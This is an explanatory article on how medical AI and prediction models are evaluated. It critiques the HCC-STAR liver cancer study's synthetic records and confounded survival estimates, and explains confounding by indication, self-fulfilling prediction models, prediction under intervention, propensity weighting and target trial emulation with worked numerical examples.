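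SEER entries are short and lack much of what a liver specialist needs, so Cui and colleagues used another language model to expand them into realistic medical records. The model invented details such as fitness and liver function. In one example from the instructions, a patient gets a poor fitness score for being 90 and having a large tumour. Three clinicians rated 140 of the records for plausibility, giving them an average of 4.81 out of 5. But the fitness scores were still invented, so HCC-STAR could not learn from the SEER patients how actual frailty had affected doctors' choices or survival.

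The treatment score measures agreement with guidelines. Cui and colleagues call their reference lists "ground truth", but these lists rank treatments by guidelines and expert consensus, not by which treatment gave the best outcome. Training also rewarded HCC-STAR for placing guideline-consistent treatments near the top, so a high score mainly shows that the training worked.

The paper describes Top-k accuracy in two ways. One is the usual count of hits, with any treatment on the reference list accepted. The stricter version also considers order:

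score = (1/k) × the sum, over treatments in both top-k lists, of 1 / (1 + difference in rank)

Suppose the reference list is surgery followed by ablation (destroying the tumour with heat or another method), and the model ranks them in the opposite order. The version that counts hits gives the model 100% for both Top-1 and Top-2. The stricter version gives it 0% for Top-1, because the first choices differ, and 50% for Top-2, because each treatment is one place out and earns half a point.

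HCC-STAR scored 79% for Top-1 and 98% for Top-3 in a test on 60 selected cases, with reference answers from a panel of three senior specialists. The Top-3 figure must come from counting hits, because under the stricter version a model whose first choice was wrong in 21% of cases could score at most about 93%. Residents scored 63% for Top-1, and more experienced attending physicians scored 67%. With HCC-STAR's help, the residents rose to 73%, while the attending physicians fell to 63%.

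A "correct" answer may make little difference to the patient, as one of the 60 cases shows. A doctor first chose ablation for a 44-year-old man with a single small tumour, then switched to surgery after reading HCC-STAR's reasoning. The switch raised the doctor's score from 0 to 1. Yet according to the same reasoning, survival after surgery is only comparable to, or slightly better than, survival after ablation.

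### Where the 51 months come from

Cui and colleagues estimated that median survival would be 51 months if patients had the treatment HCC-STAR recommended, compared with 29 months under the Barcelona guideline (BCLC) and 32 months under the Chinese one (CNLC). No patient received treatment on HCC-STAR's advice, so the researchers had to infer how long patients would have lived if they had followed it.

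For each patient in the Chinese hospital data, the researchers checked whether she had received the recommended treatment. If she had, they kept her real outcome. If not, they replaced it with the outcome of a patient who had received that treatment. They describe choosing this other patient at random in the results section and from "clinically similar cases" in the methods section, where they don't define "similar".

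If the draws were random, they could overstate survival, as they would in the invented clinic. Under "A for everyone", the 500 patients who took A keep their outcomes, and 72% of them survive. The 500 who took B get outcomes drawn at random from the A patients, so about 72% of them are counted as survivors too, even though 400 of them are frail and only 40% of frail patients survive on A.

| Rule | Survival with randomly drawn outcomes | True value |
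|---|---|---|
| A for everyone | 72% | 60% |
| A for fit, B for frail (best rule) | 65% | 65% |
| B for fit, A for frail (worst rule) | 61% | 55% |
| B for everyone | 54% | 60% |

The method prefers "A for everyone" to the best rule, and the worst rule to "B for everyone".

Differences in patients' fitness can produce a large gap in survival even when the choice of treatment makes no difference. Suppose fit liver cancer patients live 60 months and frail ones 20, whether they receive surgery or drugs. Surgeons operate mostly on fit patients, who make up 80% of the surgical group and 20% of the drug group. If a model recommended surgery for everyone, the patients whose treatment matched it would have a median survival of 60 months. The median would be 20 months for patients who matched a guideline that recommended drugs for everyone, even though following either recommendation would not change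 how long any patient lived.

Judging by the hospital data, surgical patients were probably much healthier than the others. Every patient had surgery at two of the 12 hospitals, and none did at three. At one of the two, Shenzhen People's Hospital, 95% of the 299 patients had a single tumour and none had distant metastases. At one of the three, in Harbin, 4% of the 57 patients had a single tumour and 39% had distant metastases. If HCC-STAR recommended surgery more often than the guidelines did, random draws would give many patients like those in Harbin the survival of patients like those in Shenzhen.

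That would also help explain how a model trained to follow guidelines could seem to beat the Chinese guideline by 19 months. The guideline lists surgery as one of several options for every stage from Ia to IIIa, so hypothetical survival under it depends heavily on which option the researchers assign to each patient.

Exclusions also make the survival figures harder to interpret. The survival analysis used only 4,190 of the 6,668 patients, mostly because the others had incomplete records. At one Beijing hospital, the exclusions cut the number of patients from 1,398 to 412, raised the share who had surgery from 55% to 87%, and raised the share with the worst grade of liver function from 4% to 12%. The overall direction of the bias is therefore hard to guess. The researchers also removed deaths around the time of surgery, but there were only 14 among almost 4,000 surgical patients, too few to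 matter much.

Cui and colleagues also compared survival within the groups that HCC-STAR classed as low or high risk, which should reduce the difference between surgical and other patients. HCC-STAR's advantage remained in the low-risk group but was smaller in the high-risk group, where some differences were only borderline significant. Patients in the same risk group can still differ in ways that affect whether surgeons operate, such as how much healthy liver an operation would leave.

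The researchers recognise most of this. They write that the estimates are subject to confounding by indication and are "hypothesis-generating rather than causal", and they call for prospective trials. But the abstract gives the figures of 51, 29 and 32 months without mentioning confounding, and describes the analysis only as hypothetical.

Other researchers have tried to account for how doctors chose treatments. *Causal multi-modal AI for personalized chemosensitivity prediction* (2026) evaluates rules that give chemotherapy to the breast cancer patients with the highest predicted benefit. It also uses the patients whose treatment agreed with the rule, but weights them to adjust for doctors' non-random choices. It then compares their weighted outcomes with those of all patients under normal care, rather than with those of the unmatched patients. Frailty that wasn't recorded would still distort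 the estimate, because the weights can't adjust for it.

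## How do past treatment decisions distort models that predict outcomes?

Many medical models predict an outcome, such as death within a year or a complication after surgery, and a clinician uses the prediction to choose a treatment. Evaluators check these predictions against what happened to past patients, which depended partly on the treatments those patients received. The outcome labels therefore include the effects of past treatment, so how well clinicians chose matters even when a model doesn't recommend treatments.

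In the original version of the invented clinic, 80% of fit patients took drug A and 20% took drug B. A model that predicts survival from fitness alone will give fit patients this figure:

predicted survival = (0.8 × 80%) + (0.2 × 70%) = 78%

The prediction is accurate, because 390 of the 500 fit patients survived. But it averages survival on A and survival on B, weighted by how often clinicians prescribed each drug. It will be wrong if their prescribing changes, and it doesn't show a patient's chances of survival on either drug.

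Past treatment decisions distort these models most when clinicians give very ill patients an effective treatment. Those patients do well, so the model classes them as low-risk.

### Pneumonia and asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a research project that ran into this problem in the mid-1990s. The researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. One method produced readable rules, including one that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate below the average.

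Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of asthma patients die in intensive care but 25% would die at home, while 11% of other patients die in hospital and 13% would die at home. A model trained on the hospital's records will rate the asthma patients as safer to send home. Sending 100 of them home would lead to 20 more deaths, compared with two more for 100 of the other patients.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, a network had an *AUC* of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers still rejected the networks for use on patients. They could have fixed the asthma problem, but they could not see what similar patterns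 a network had learned. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma was protective, but they could fix that by changing the number the model attached to asthma.

Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer type of readable model on 14,199 of these patients, 1,542 of whom had died. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk of death, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspect that patients with these conditions also received earlier or more aggressive care. They propose that experts inspect the model and remove or redraw such patterns. This works only if an expert notices the pattern, and the records do not contain the correct figure to replace it with. Caruana (2022) noted in a talk that these patterns improve the model's score on an ordinary accuracy test, because the test patients received the same care.

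### Three ways of handling treatment

Developers usually include past treatment as a predictor, limit the data to only treated or only untreated patients, or ignore treatment. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025) show in *The Risks of Risk Assessment* that each approach can mislead a doctor who takes the output as a prediction of what would happen if the patient had the treatment. They call these errors "causal blind spots".

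PREDICT, a model based on more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, includes blood pressure medication as a predictor of cardiovascular disease. For one 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes the medication, it gives a five-year risk of 15%. If a doctor changes the medication entry to "no" and nothing else, the predicted risk falls to 11%. The prediction is higher with medication because people who take it often have a history of high blood pressure, which raises their risk but isn't included in the model. This is another example of confounding by indication, so the lower figure is not a reason for the woman to stop taking her tablets.

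Including a predictor in a model can also hide part of the effect of a treatment, or of a habit such as smoking. In a study of 17 million British adults, smokers seemed less likely to die of COVID-19 than non-smokers. One likely reason is that the model adjusted for respiratory diseases, which smoking causes, and so removed some of smoking's harm from the estimate. The researchers had warned against interpreting the result as causal, but France nearly left smokers out of its measures to shield vulnerable people.

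Using only untreated patients doesn't solve the problem. If PREDICT's developers had left out everyone on blood pressure medication, the model would still have given the 75-year-old a risk of about 11%, because it would have learned from healthier people. Using only treated patients causes problems too. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes for patients on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart or lungs. All 58 used only patients who had received ECMO, yet 11 explicitly aimed to help doctors decide whether to start it. Those 11 studies had no data on patients whom doctors had judged unsuitable for ECMO, although a new patient might resemble them.

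If developers ignore treatment, the model predicts risk under current care. QRISK3, which British family doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, predicts the risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years. Its developers ignored statins that people started during those years. A patient's predicted risk may therefore be low partly because similar people later took statins, and her risk without them could be higher.

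In the invented clinic, a model that lacks data on fitness goes wrong in all three cases:

| How the developer handles the drug | Predicted survival | Survival if every patient took the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Includes it as a predictor | 72% on A, 54% on B | 60% on A, 60% on B |
| Uses only patients who took A | 72% on A | 60% on A |
| Ignores it | 63% | 60% on A, 60% on B |

Adding fitness to the model would correct the first two rows, because fitness is the only confounder in this clinic. It would not correct the third row, because the model would then predict 78% for fit patients and 48% for frail ones, and each figure would still combine outcomes from patients on both drugs.

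### How a harmful decision can improve a model's score

In *From algorithms to action* (2024), van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues imagine a model for advanced lung cancer that predicts survival from how fast a tumour grew before treatment. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, and the model predicts this correctly. A doctor might conclude that these patients won't live long enough to benefit from palliative radiotherapy, which aims to relieve the disease rather than cure it. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the doctor would withhold it from the patients who would benefit most.

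Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. Radiotherapy doesn't help the patients with slow-growing tumours, but it raises six-month survival from 20% to 40% among those with fast-growing tumours.

| Who receives radiotherapy | Alive, slow-growing | Alive, fast-growing | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, as before the model | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

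Twenty more patients die, and the AUC rises because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart. The model would have looked accurate in a study of new patients under the old practice, and it would look even more accurate in a study where doctors used it. The model could also satisfy the American Joint Committee on Cancer's checklist for such models, which allows developers to ignore treatment.

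Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when this can happen. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors act on it, and harmful if a group of patients does worse than before. Their proof covers a simple case, in which the treatment, the outcome and the patient characteristic each have two possible values. It also makes three assumptions:

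- Before the model, doctors treated everyone or no one.
- With the model, they treat only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold, which includes some patients and excludes others.
- The mix of patients stays the same.

If the outcome is survival and the treatment never lowers a group's chance of it, the AUC cannot fall once doctors start using the model. Whether the model does harm depends on what doctors did before. The AUC rises both when they used to treat everyone, so the model takes an effective treatment away from some patients, and when they used to treat no one, so the model gives some patients an effective treatment they would not have had.

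More generally, a change in the AUC can be good or bad news, as this table shows for the same simple setting:

| Whom doctors treat with the model | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the best predicted survival | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with the best predicted survival | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at highest risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
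| Patients at highest risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The last row describes a common hope for prediction models. Doctors find the people most likely to have a heart attack and give them a drug they would not otherwise have had. If the drug works, fewer of these people have heart attacks, so their outcomes look more like everyone else's and the AUC falls. A hospital that dropped the model because of its falling AUC would lose a tool that was helping to prevent heart attacks.

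These conditions do not include the model's accuracy on past patients, so a high AUC on historical data, even from several other hospitals, does not guarantee that decisions based on the model will help.

Another common check is *calibration*. A model is calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 40% chance of survival, 40% survive. The model in the radiotherapy example would fail this check, because it predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% now survive. But a model that led doctors to add an effective treatment would also fail, because patients would do better than it predicted.

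Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues also prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if, for each type of patient it distinguishes, treatment stayed the same or the change did not affect the average outcome. Continued good calibration is therefore a sign that the model did not improve the predicted outcome on average, and it doesn't rule out harm. A new treatment might leave survival unchanged but cause severe side effects, or help half of a group and hurt the other half equally.

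The proof shows that harmful self-fulfilling models are possible but does not establish how common they are. In simulations, they arose without extreme treatment effects, and some raised the AUC by more than 0.1. But the proof does not cover clinics where doctors already treat some patients and not others, as most do. The researchers do not document a hospital where such a model has been used. Their closest real example is the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor prognosis from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. They give no evidence that the score has harmed anyone, but its use assumes, as in the radiotherapy example, that patients with a poor prognosis have little to gain from treatment.

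### Outcomes that exist only if a doctor looked

In the cases discussed so far, every patient had a recorded outcome. But some models predict a test result, which exists only if a doctor ordered the test. Researchers call such outcomes *selective labels*.

In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) studied 246,265 visits to the emergency department of a large American hospital to find out whether doctors were testing the right patients for a blocked coronary artery. Doctors tested for one after 2.9% of visits. Of the patients they tested, 14.6% later had a stent (a tube that holds the artery open) or bypass surgery. Mullainathan and Obermeyer counted a test as positive if one of these treatments followed, so their label for a blockage was a recorded treatment.

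Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a model on the tested patients and applied it to visits they had set aside for checking. Doctors had found 266 blockages among these patients. At face value, the model's predictions implied that testing the untested high-risk patients would have found another 2,738, meaning doctors had missed about ten blockages for every one they found. The researchers consider this implausible because the doctors could see things that were missing from the data. For some patients, the researchers also had an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. Including it lowered the predicted risk for 97.5% of these patients and for all of the highest-risk untested patients.

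The researchers therefore looked at deaths and serious heart problems in the next 30 days, outcomes that did not depend on the decision to test. These affected 1.1% of untested patients overall but 15.6% of those in the highest-risk group, which made up only 0.15% of untested patients. Guidelines suggest considering a test when the risk is above 2%. The true rates may be higher, because the hospital recorded non-fatal problems only if patients came back to it or its partners.

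Doctors might still have had a good reason not to test these patients, such as frailty that ruled out a stent. To check, Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared shifts, since some staff order more tests than others and patients do not choose who is on duty. High-risk patients who arrived during the shifts with the most testing were 2.5 percentage points, or about a third, less likely to die in the next year. This is much better evidence of missed blockages than the model's predictions. The comparison assumes that similar patients arrive on each shift, and their recorded characteristics were largely balanced. The doctors also ordered many tests of little value, with 62% of tests costing more than $150,000 per year of life saved.

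Doctors' decisions to test can affect a model's inputs as well as its labels. In Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia data, patients without a recorded result for a common kidney test had a lower predicted risk, probably because doctors tend not to order it for people who look well. A missing result is informative only after a doctor has decided which tests to order, so the model may do worse if a hospital runs it earlier. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) recommends that hospitals examine how a model's inputs and outcomes came about, and test the model under the conditions in which they will use it.

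### Predicting the outcome of a stated treatment

A doctor choosing between treatments needs a *prediction under intervention*, meaning the expected outcome if a patient were to receive a given treatment. For treatment *a* and patient characteristics X, this is E[Y(*a*) | X], the same average that defined the optimal treatment earlier. An ordinary model estimates E[Y | X], the average outcome under whatever care such patients received. For fit patients in the invented clinic, the ordinary prediction is 78%, while the predictions under intervention are 80% for A and 70% for B.

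To make such predictions from past records, developers need data on everything that affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Van Geloven and colleagues note that the model need not use these variables as predictors. For example, a developer might use detailed notes on frailty to correct for confounding, then produce a model that uses only age and stage. Follow-up should start when the doctor makes the decision, and predictors should be measured before treatment.

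Developers can also build a treatment's effect from randomised trials into the model, but this can make the model less accurate on past patients. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) says that models trained on records often associate blood pressure drugs with higher risk, as PREDICT does. That association helps a model predict what happened under past care, and replacing it with the drugs' protective effect loses that information.

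Repeated visits can also lead a model to count part of a treatment's benefit twice. Suppose a patient's blood pressure falls from 140 to 130 after she starts a drug. If the model includes both the drug's full effect and the new reading at her next visit, it will count the benefit of the lower blood pressure twice. Sperrin and colleagues' first solution is to keep using the reading of 140. Their final model, tested on data from 4 million people in the United Kingdom, makes an ordinary prediction at the first visit and then adjusts it for the effects of later changes. The average gap between predicted and observed risk was about 0.1 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for a version built entirely around causal effects. But the method requires developers to know how each treatment affects each risk factor, and how each risk factor affects the disease.

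These predictions are hard to check, because a prediction of what would happen without treatment has no recorded outcome to match if the patient was treated. An obvious solution is to check it only on patients who went untreated, but they may differ from the rest. Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, propose a correction:

1. Apply the model to every patient in the validation data.
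2. Follow each patient only for as long as she keeps to the stated treatment.
3. Give the patients who remain more weight if people like them were unlikely to keep to it.
4. Compare the predictions with the weighted outcomes.

Suppose a model predicts survival without a transplant, and five equally ill patients are waiting for a liver. After three months, four receive a transplant and one continues to wait. At that point, the researchers stop following the four and start counting the fifth as five people. Without this weighting, the evaluation of the model would rely too heavily on patients who were well enough to be low on the list.

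Keogh and van Geloven tried this on data from 43,190 people on the American liver transplant waiting list. The outcome was death, or removal from the list because of worsening health, within three years. The average predicted risk was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one, and both figures were close to the weighted outcomes. The model was much better at ranking patients by their risk without a transplant than by their risk with one. Its *c-index*, a version of the AUC that accounts for when events happen, was 0.749 without a transplant and 0.561 with one. The model could therefore help identify who most needs a liver, but it was little better than chance at identifying who would do badly after receiving one.

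The method works only if the records contain all the confounders and the researchers correctly estimate each patient's chance of keeping to the treatment. It also requires overlap, because if every patient of a certain type receives a transplant, the records contain no similar patients without one to represent them. Keogh and van Geloven broke such assumptions in simulations. The weighted results were then biased too, but in 58 of 64 comparisons they were closer to the truth than results from the simple check on patients who had followed the treatment.

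### When an ordinary prediction is enough

Some predictions don't need to answer a "what if" question. The article *Fixing the Leaky Pipe* argues that too few prediction models in cancer care reach the clinic. It notes that doctors tend to be too optimistic, and that better predictions could help patients decide what to tell their families and how to prepare for the end of life. If a patient will receive the usual care anyway, her expected survival under that care is more useful for these purposes than an estimate of her survival without treatment.

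A model that forecasts outcomes well can be dangerous when used to choose treatments. Caruana said the pneumonia model was good for health insurers but needed repair before doctors could use it to choose treatments. An insurer that wants to forecast deaths under current care has no reason to remove the effect of intensive care on patients with asthma. Testing the forecast's accuracy on recent patients is a fair way to evaluate it, though it will need updating when care changes.

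*From algorithms to action* says an ordinary model may also be enough to guide treatment if a hospital can cheaply test its effect in a randomised trial. The trial would show whether patients do better when doctors have the model, whatever its predictions mean. Where a trial is unethical or too expensive, the paper recommends prediction under intervention.

A prediction meant for planning can easily change treatment. *Fixing the Leaky Pipe* lists fewer decisions to pursue overly aggressive care in the last months of life as a benefit of better prognosis. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives a starker example, in which doctors withdraw life support because a model predicts that a patient will probably die. When she dies, the prediction will count as correct, even if she would have survived with treatment.

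## Can statistical adjustment recover the effect of a treatment that was not given?

To find out whether a model recommended the better treatment, an evaluator has to estimate how patients would have done on a treatment they did not receive. Several methods can do this, including the weighting that Keogh and van Geloven applied to the liver transplant waiting list. All of them rely on similar patients who did receive the treatment, so the accuracy of their estimates is limited by the information available to judge which patients are similar.

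### The assumptions

The most troublesome assumption is *no unmeasured confounding*. Among patients with the same recorded characteristics X, the choice of treatment must be unrelated to how they would do on each option. If T is the treatment a patient received, statisticians write this as Y(*a*) ⟂ T | X. The assumption holds in the invented clinic if the database records fitness, because fit patients who took drug A and fit patients who took drug B would have done equally well if given the same drug. Feuerriegel and colleagues warn that if a confounder is missing, the estimated effect can even have the wrong sign, so that a harmful treatment looks helpful.

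Overlap requires every kind of patient to have some chance of receiving each treatment compared, or P(T = *a* | X = *x*) > 0. According to Doutreligne and colleagues, this is the only assumption that researchers can test with the data.

Treatments must also be *well defined*, so that a patient's recorded outcome is her potential outcome under the treatment listed: Y = Y(*a*) if T = *a*. SEER's yes-or-no chemotherapy field does not meet this condition because "yes" covers very different treatments, so "survival on chemotherapy" has no single meaning. Most methods also assume that treating one patient does not change another's outcome, which is reasonable for cancer drugs but not for vaccines.

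### Regression, weighting and doubly robust estimation

*Outcome regression* uses a model m(*a*, *x*) that predicts the average outcome for patients with characteristics *x* who received treatment *a*. The researcher applies it to all *n* patients, whatever they received, and averages the predictions:

estimate for *a* = (1/*n*) × Σ m(*a*, Xᵢ)

In the original version of the clinic, 80% of fit patients and 40% of frail patients on A survived. Half of all patients are fit, so the adjusted survival estimate for A is (0.5 × 80%) + (0.5 × 40%) = 60%. The same calculation for B gives (0.5 × 70%) + (0.5 × 50%) = 60%. Both estimates are correct, whereas the unadjusted survival rates were 72% for A and 54% for B.

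*Propensity weighting* uses a model of the doctors' choices instead. The *propensity score* e(*a*, *x*) is the probability that a patient with characteristics *x* receives treatment *a*. Each patient who received *a* counts 1/e times, so a patient whose treatment was unusual for her type represents the many similar patients who received something else:

estimate for *a* = (1/*n*) × Σ Yᵢ / e(*a*, Xᵢ), summed over the patients who received *a*

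| Patients on A | Number | Survivors | Propensity | Weight | Weighted number | Weighted survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | 400 | 320 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 500 | 400 |
| Frail | 100 | 40 | 0.2 | 5 | 500 | 200 |

The weighted group has the same mix of fit and frail patients as the whole clinic, and 600 of its 1,000 members survive. Weighting also gives a 60% survival rate for B.

Weighting becomes unreliable when overlap is poor, meaning that nearly all patients of some kind got the same treatment. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients, 500 of them fit, and doctors give A to 99% of the fit patients. Only five fit patients would get B, and each would count as 100 people. One death among those five would lower the estimated survival on B for the whole clinic by 10 percentage points.

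Both methods need a correct model, either of the outcome or of the doctors' choices. *Doubly robust estimation* combines them and needs only one of the two to be right:

estimate for *a* = (1/*n*) × Σ [ m(*a*, Xᵢ) + (1/e(*a*, Xᵢ)) × (Yᵢ − m(*a*, Xᵢ)) ]

The part after the plus sign applies only to patients who received *a*. It weights the regression's errors for those patients and uses them to correct the prediction. Suppose the regression leaves out fitness and predicts 72% survival on A for everyone. Among the 400 fit patients on A, 32 more survive than predicted, which becomes 40 after weighting. Among the 100 frail patients on A, 32 fewer survive, which becomes 160. The correction is (40 − 160) / 1,000 = −12 percentage points, so the estimate is again 60%. If instead the regression is right and the propensity scores are wrong, the weighted errors average zero and the estimate is still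 60%.

None of this helps if the database doesn't record fitness at all. The propensity score is then 0.5 for everyone, because half of all patients took A. Every patient counts twice, so the estimates are 72% for A and 54% for B, the same as in the simple comparison. Regression and doubly robust estimation give the same figures. Machine learning can find complicated relationships between the recorded characteristics and survival, but it can't recover a characteristic that the database leaves out.

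Adjusting for a poor measure of fitness is only slightly better than not adjusting at all. Suppose the database correctly classifies 80% of fit patients and 80% of frail patients, and the errors are random. Adjusting for this measure gives 69% for A and 56% for B, so about three-quarters of the false gap remains. Among the patients recorded as frail, 60% survive on A and 51% on B, so a model that wrongly recommends A for frail patients would appear to be right. Real databases often have measures like this. *Evaluation of the Use of Cancer Registry Data for Comparative Effectiveness Research* (Kumar, Guss and colleagues, 2020) reports that the National Cancer Database, a large American hospital-based registry, includes an index of patients' other illnesses that may give only a rough idea of how ill they are.

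### Copying a trial

The formulas don't specify which patients to include or when to start counting survival. In *target trial emulation*, the researcher decides both by writing the protocol of a randomised trial that would answer the research question, then copying each part of it as closely as the records allow. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target trial emulation in oncology*, trace the framework to a 2016 proposal by Miguel Hernán and James Robins.

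For example, in the Swedish study *Trastuzumab in early curative breast cancer*, Voelskow, Garcia-Albeniz and colleagues (2025) emulated two American trials, B-31 and N9831, whose results researchers had analysed together. The trials tested whether adding trastuzumab to chemotherapy after surgery helps patients with HER2-positive breast cancer, the type that trastuzumab targets.

| Part of the protocol | The trials | The Swedish emulation |
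|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Early HER2-positive cancer, completely removed; no serious heart disease | Nearly the same, with heart disease identified from diagnoses and prescriptions rather than heart tests |
| Treatment strategies | A set course of chemotherapy, with or without trastuzumab | Any chemotherapy, with trastuzumab started within 14 weeks or never |
| Assignment | Random | Treated as random among women with similar recorded characteristics, such as age, tumour size and income |
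| Time zero (start of follow-up) | Random assignment | First day of chemotherapy |
| End of follow-up | Five years | Five years |
| Outcome | Survival without a recurrence or new cancer; overall survival | The same, from eight linked registers |
| Comparison | Everyone, as assigned | Women for as long as they kept to a strategy |

The difficult part is choosing time zero, because on the first day of chemotherapy nobody can tell from the register which women will go on to have trastuzumab. Sorting them by whether they later received it would create immortal time bias, since a woman who died in week five could never have joined the trastuzumab group.

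Voelskow and colleagues avoided this with *clone-censor-weight*. They entered most of the 1,578 women twice, once under each strategy, and stopped following a copy when the woman departed from its strategy. Follow-up of the "never" copy ended in the week she started trastuzumab, and follow-up of the "within 14 weeks" copy ended at week 14 if she had not started. If a woman died in week five without having started, her death therefore counted under both strategies. The researchers then used weights to correct for differences between women who stayed on a strategy and those who left it.

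Emulation also deals with *prevalent user bias*, which arises when a study includes people who were already taking a drug. Those it harmed early on have already died, fallen ill or stopped taking it, so those who remain make it look safe. Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*, give the example of hormone replacement therapy. One study compared women on the therapy with women who were not, and its results suggested that the therapy lowered the risk of heart disease, but a randomised trial found that it raised the risk. Other researchers reanalysed the first study's data, comparing women who were just starting the therapy with women who did not start it, and found an increase similar to the trial's.

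How researchers set up a comparison can matter a great deal even when the data stay the same. Hansford and colleagues describe two cancer studies in which researchers analysed their data with immortal time bias and then without it. The trial result for ovarian cancer comes from *Target trial emulation studies in oncology* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026).

| Question | Hazard ratio with immortal time bias | Hazard ratio from the emulation | Hazard ratio from the trial |
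|---|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy for ovarian cancer | 0.56 | 1.12 | 1.01 |
| Shorter or longer chemotherapy for colon cancer | 3.33 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The exact match for colon cancer was partly luck. The emulation's 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with its data, ran from 0.43 to 2.14, so shorter treatment could have halved the death rate or doubled it.

Emulation does not remove confounding or errors in the records. It can also introduce bias when researchers select eligible patients, as Doutreligne and colleagues show with an example from intensive care. Albumin is an expensive fluid given to patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Because it is expensive, hospitals are likely to enter a billing code for sepsis whenever they give it, but they may enter the code only for the sickest patients when they give a cheap fluid. If researchers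 use the code to select patients, the albumin group will be less ill than the comparison group, and albumin will look better than it is.

Many studies described as emulations still get the timing wrong. Huang and colleagues reviewed 54 emulations of cancer treatments and judged that 30 were subject to immortal time bias. Only four had registered a protocol in advance, so readers of the others could not check whether the researchers had changed the analysis after seeing the results.

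The TARGET statement is meant to make such problems easier to spot. JAMA published it on 3 September 2025, according to CAUSALab's *TARGET 2025 Guidelines Published in JAMA*. In *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*, Cashin, Hansford and colleagues list 21 items for researchers to report, including each part of the target trial, how they emulated it, and which assumptions they made because treatments were not assigned at random. Lumbard (2025), in *Raising the bar for causal inference*, announced that PLOS Medicine asks for these items in new emulation studies. TARGET does not score a study's quality, and a study can report every item and still lack data on frailty.

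### How often adjusted results match trials

Researchers can test these methods on questions that a randomised trial has already answered. Kumar and colleagues did this for 141 cancer trials that the NCCN guidelines cite. For each trial, they selected similar patients from the National Cancer Database and estimated the treatment's effect on survival in three ways.

| | No adjustment | Regression | Propensity weighting |
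|---|---|---|---|
| Registry hazard ratio within the trial's 95% confidence interval | 56% | 70% | 64% |
| Correlation with the trials' hazard ratios | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Significant difference in the registry, among 92 trials that found none | 67% | 62% | 64% |
| Significant result in favour of the worse treatment, among 49 trials that found a difference | 20% | 2% | 8% |

Adjustment was most useful for avoiding the worst mistake, which was significantly favouring the wrong treatment. Among the 49 trials that had found a difference, the registry analysis made this mistake for ten without adjustment and for one with regression. Adjustment made little difference to false positives. The registry analysis found a significant difference in survival for more than 60% of the trials that had found none.

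Some of these alarms may be real effects that the trials were too small to detect, since the median trial had 396 patients and the median registry analysis had 6,543. But a large sample also makes a small bias statistically significant, and the registry data cannot show which explanation is right. The low correlations are partly due to the size of the trials, because small trials give imprecise results that even a perfect registry analysis would not have matched exactly.

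Emulations seem to do better. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, compared 106 emulations with the trials they copied, 19 of them in oncology. They classed 62 as "close", meaning that the comparison treatment and the outcome resembled the trial's, and that the trial had no features that are hard to copy from records, such as treatment that began in hospital or took a long time to work.

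| | Kumar and colleagues, regression | Wang and colleagues, all emulations | Wang and colleagues, close emulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate within the trial's 95% confidence interval | 70% | 69% | 79% |
| Same conclusion on statistical significance | 46% | 50% | 58% |
| Correlation with trials | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.83 |

The emulations have a much higher correlation with trial results than the registry analyses do, but on the other two measures the full set of emulations does only about as well. Correlation depends partly on which trials are chosen, and tends to be higher when some treatments work very well and others do not, and when trials are large enough to give precise results. A precise trial also has a narrower confidence interval, so an estimate is less likely to fall inside it. The advantage of emulation over ordinary registry research is therefore probably real but smaller than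 the gap between 0.26 and 0.83 suggests.

The researchers who emulated the trials also knew the trials' results. Wang and colleagues note that every emulation came after the trial's publication, and only 17 of the 49 studies had a public protocol. A researcher who knows the trial's result may keep adjusting an analysis until it agrees, or may not publish one that doesn't. Hemkens and colleagues looked at studies of routine health data published before the matching trials and found that the studies markedly overestimated the benefits of treatment. These studies were not emulations, so poor design may explain some of the difference.

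Emulations have matched trials less often in cancer. Huang and colleagues found 21 cancer emulations that could be compared with a trial. In 15 of them, the estimate fell within the trial's confidence interval, but only nine of those 15 also agreed with the trial on statistical significance. RCT-DUPLICATE, an American project, used insurance claims to emulate 32 trials across several diseases, and 21 of the emulations met both conditions.

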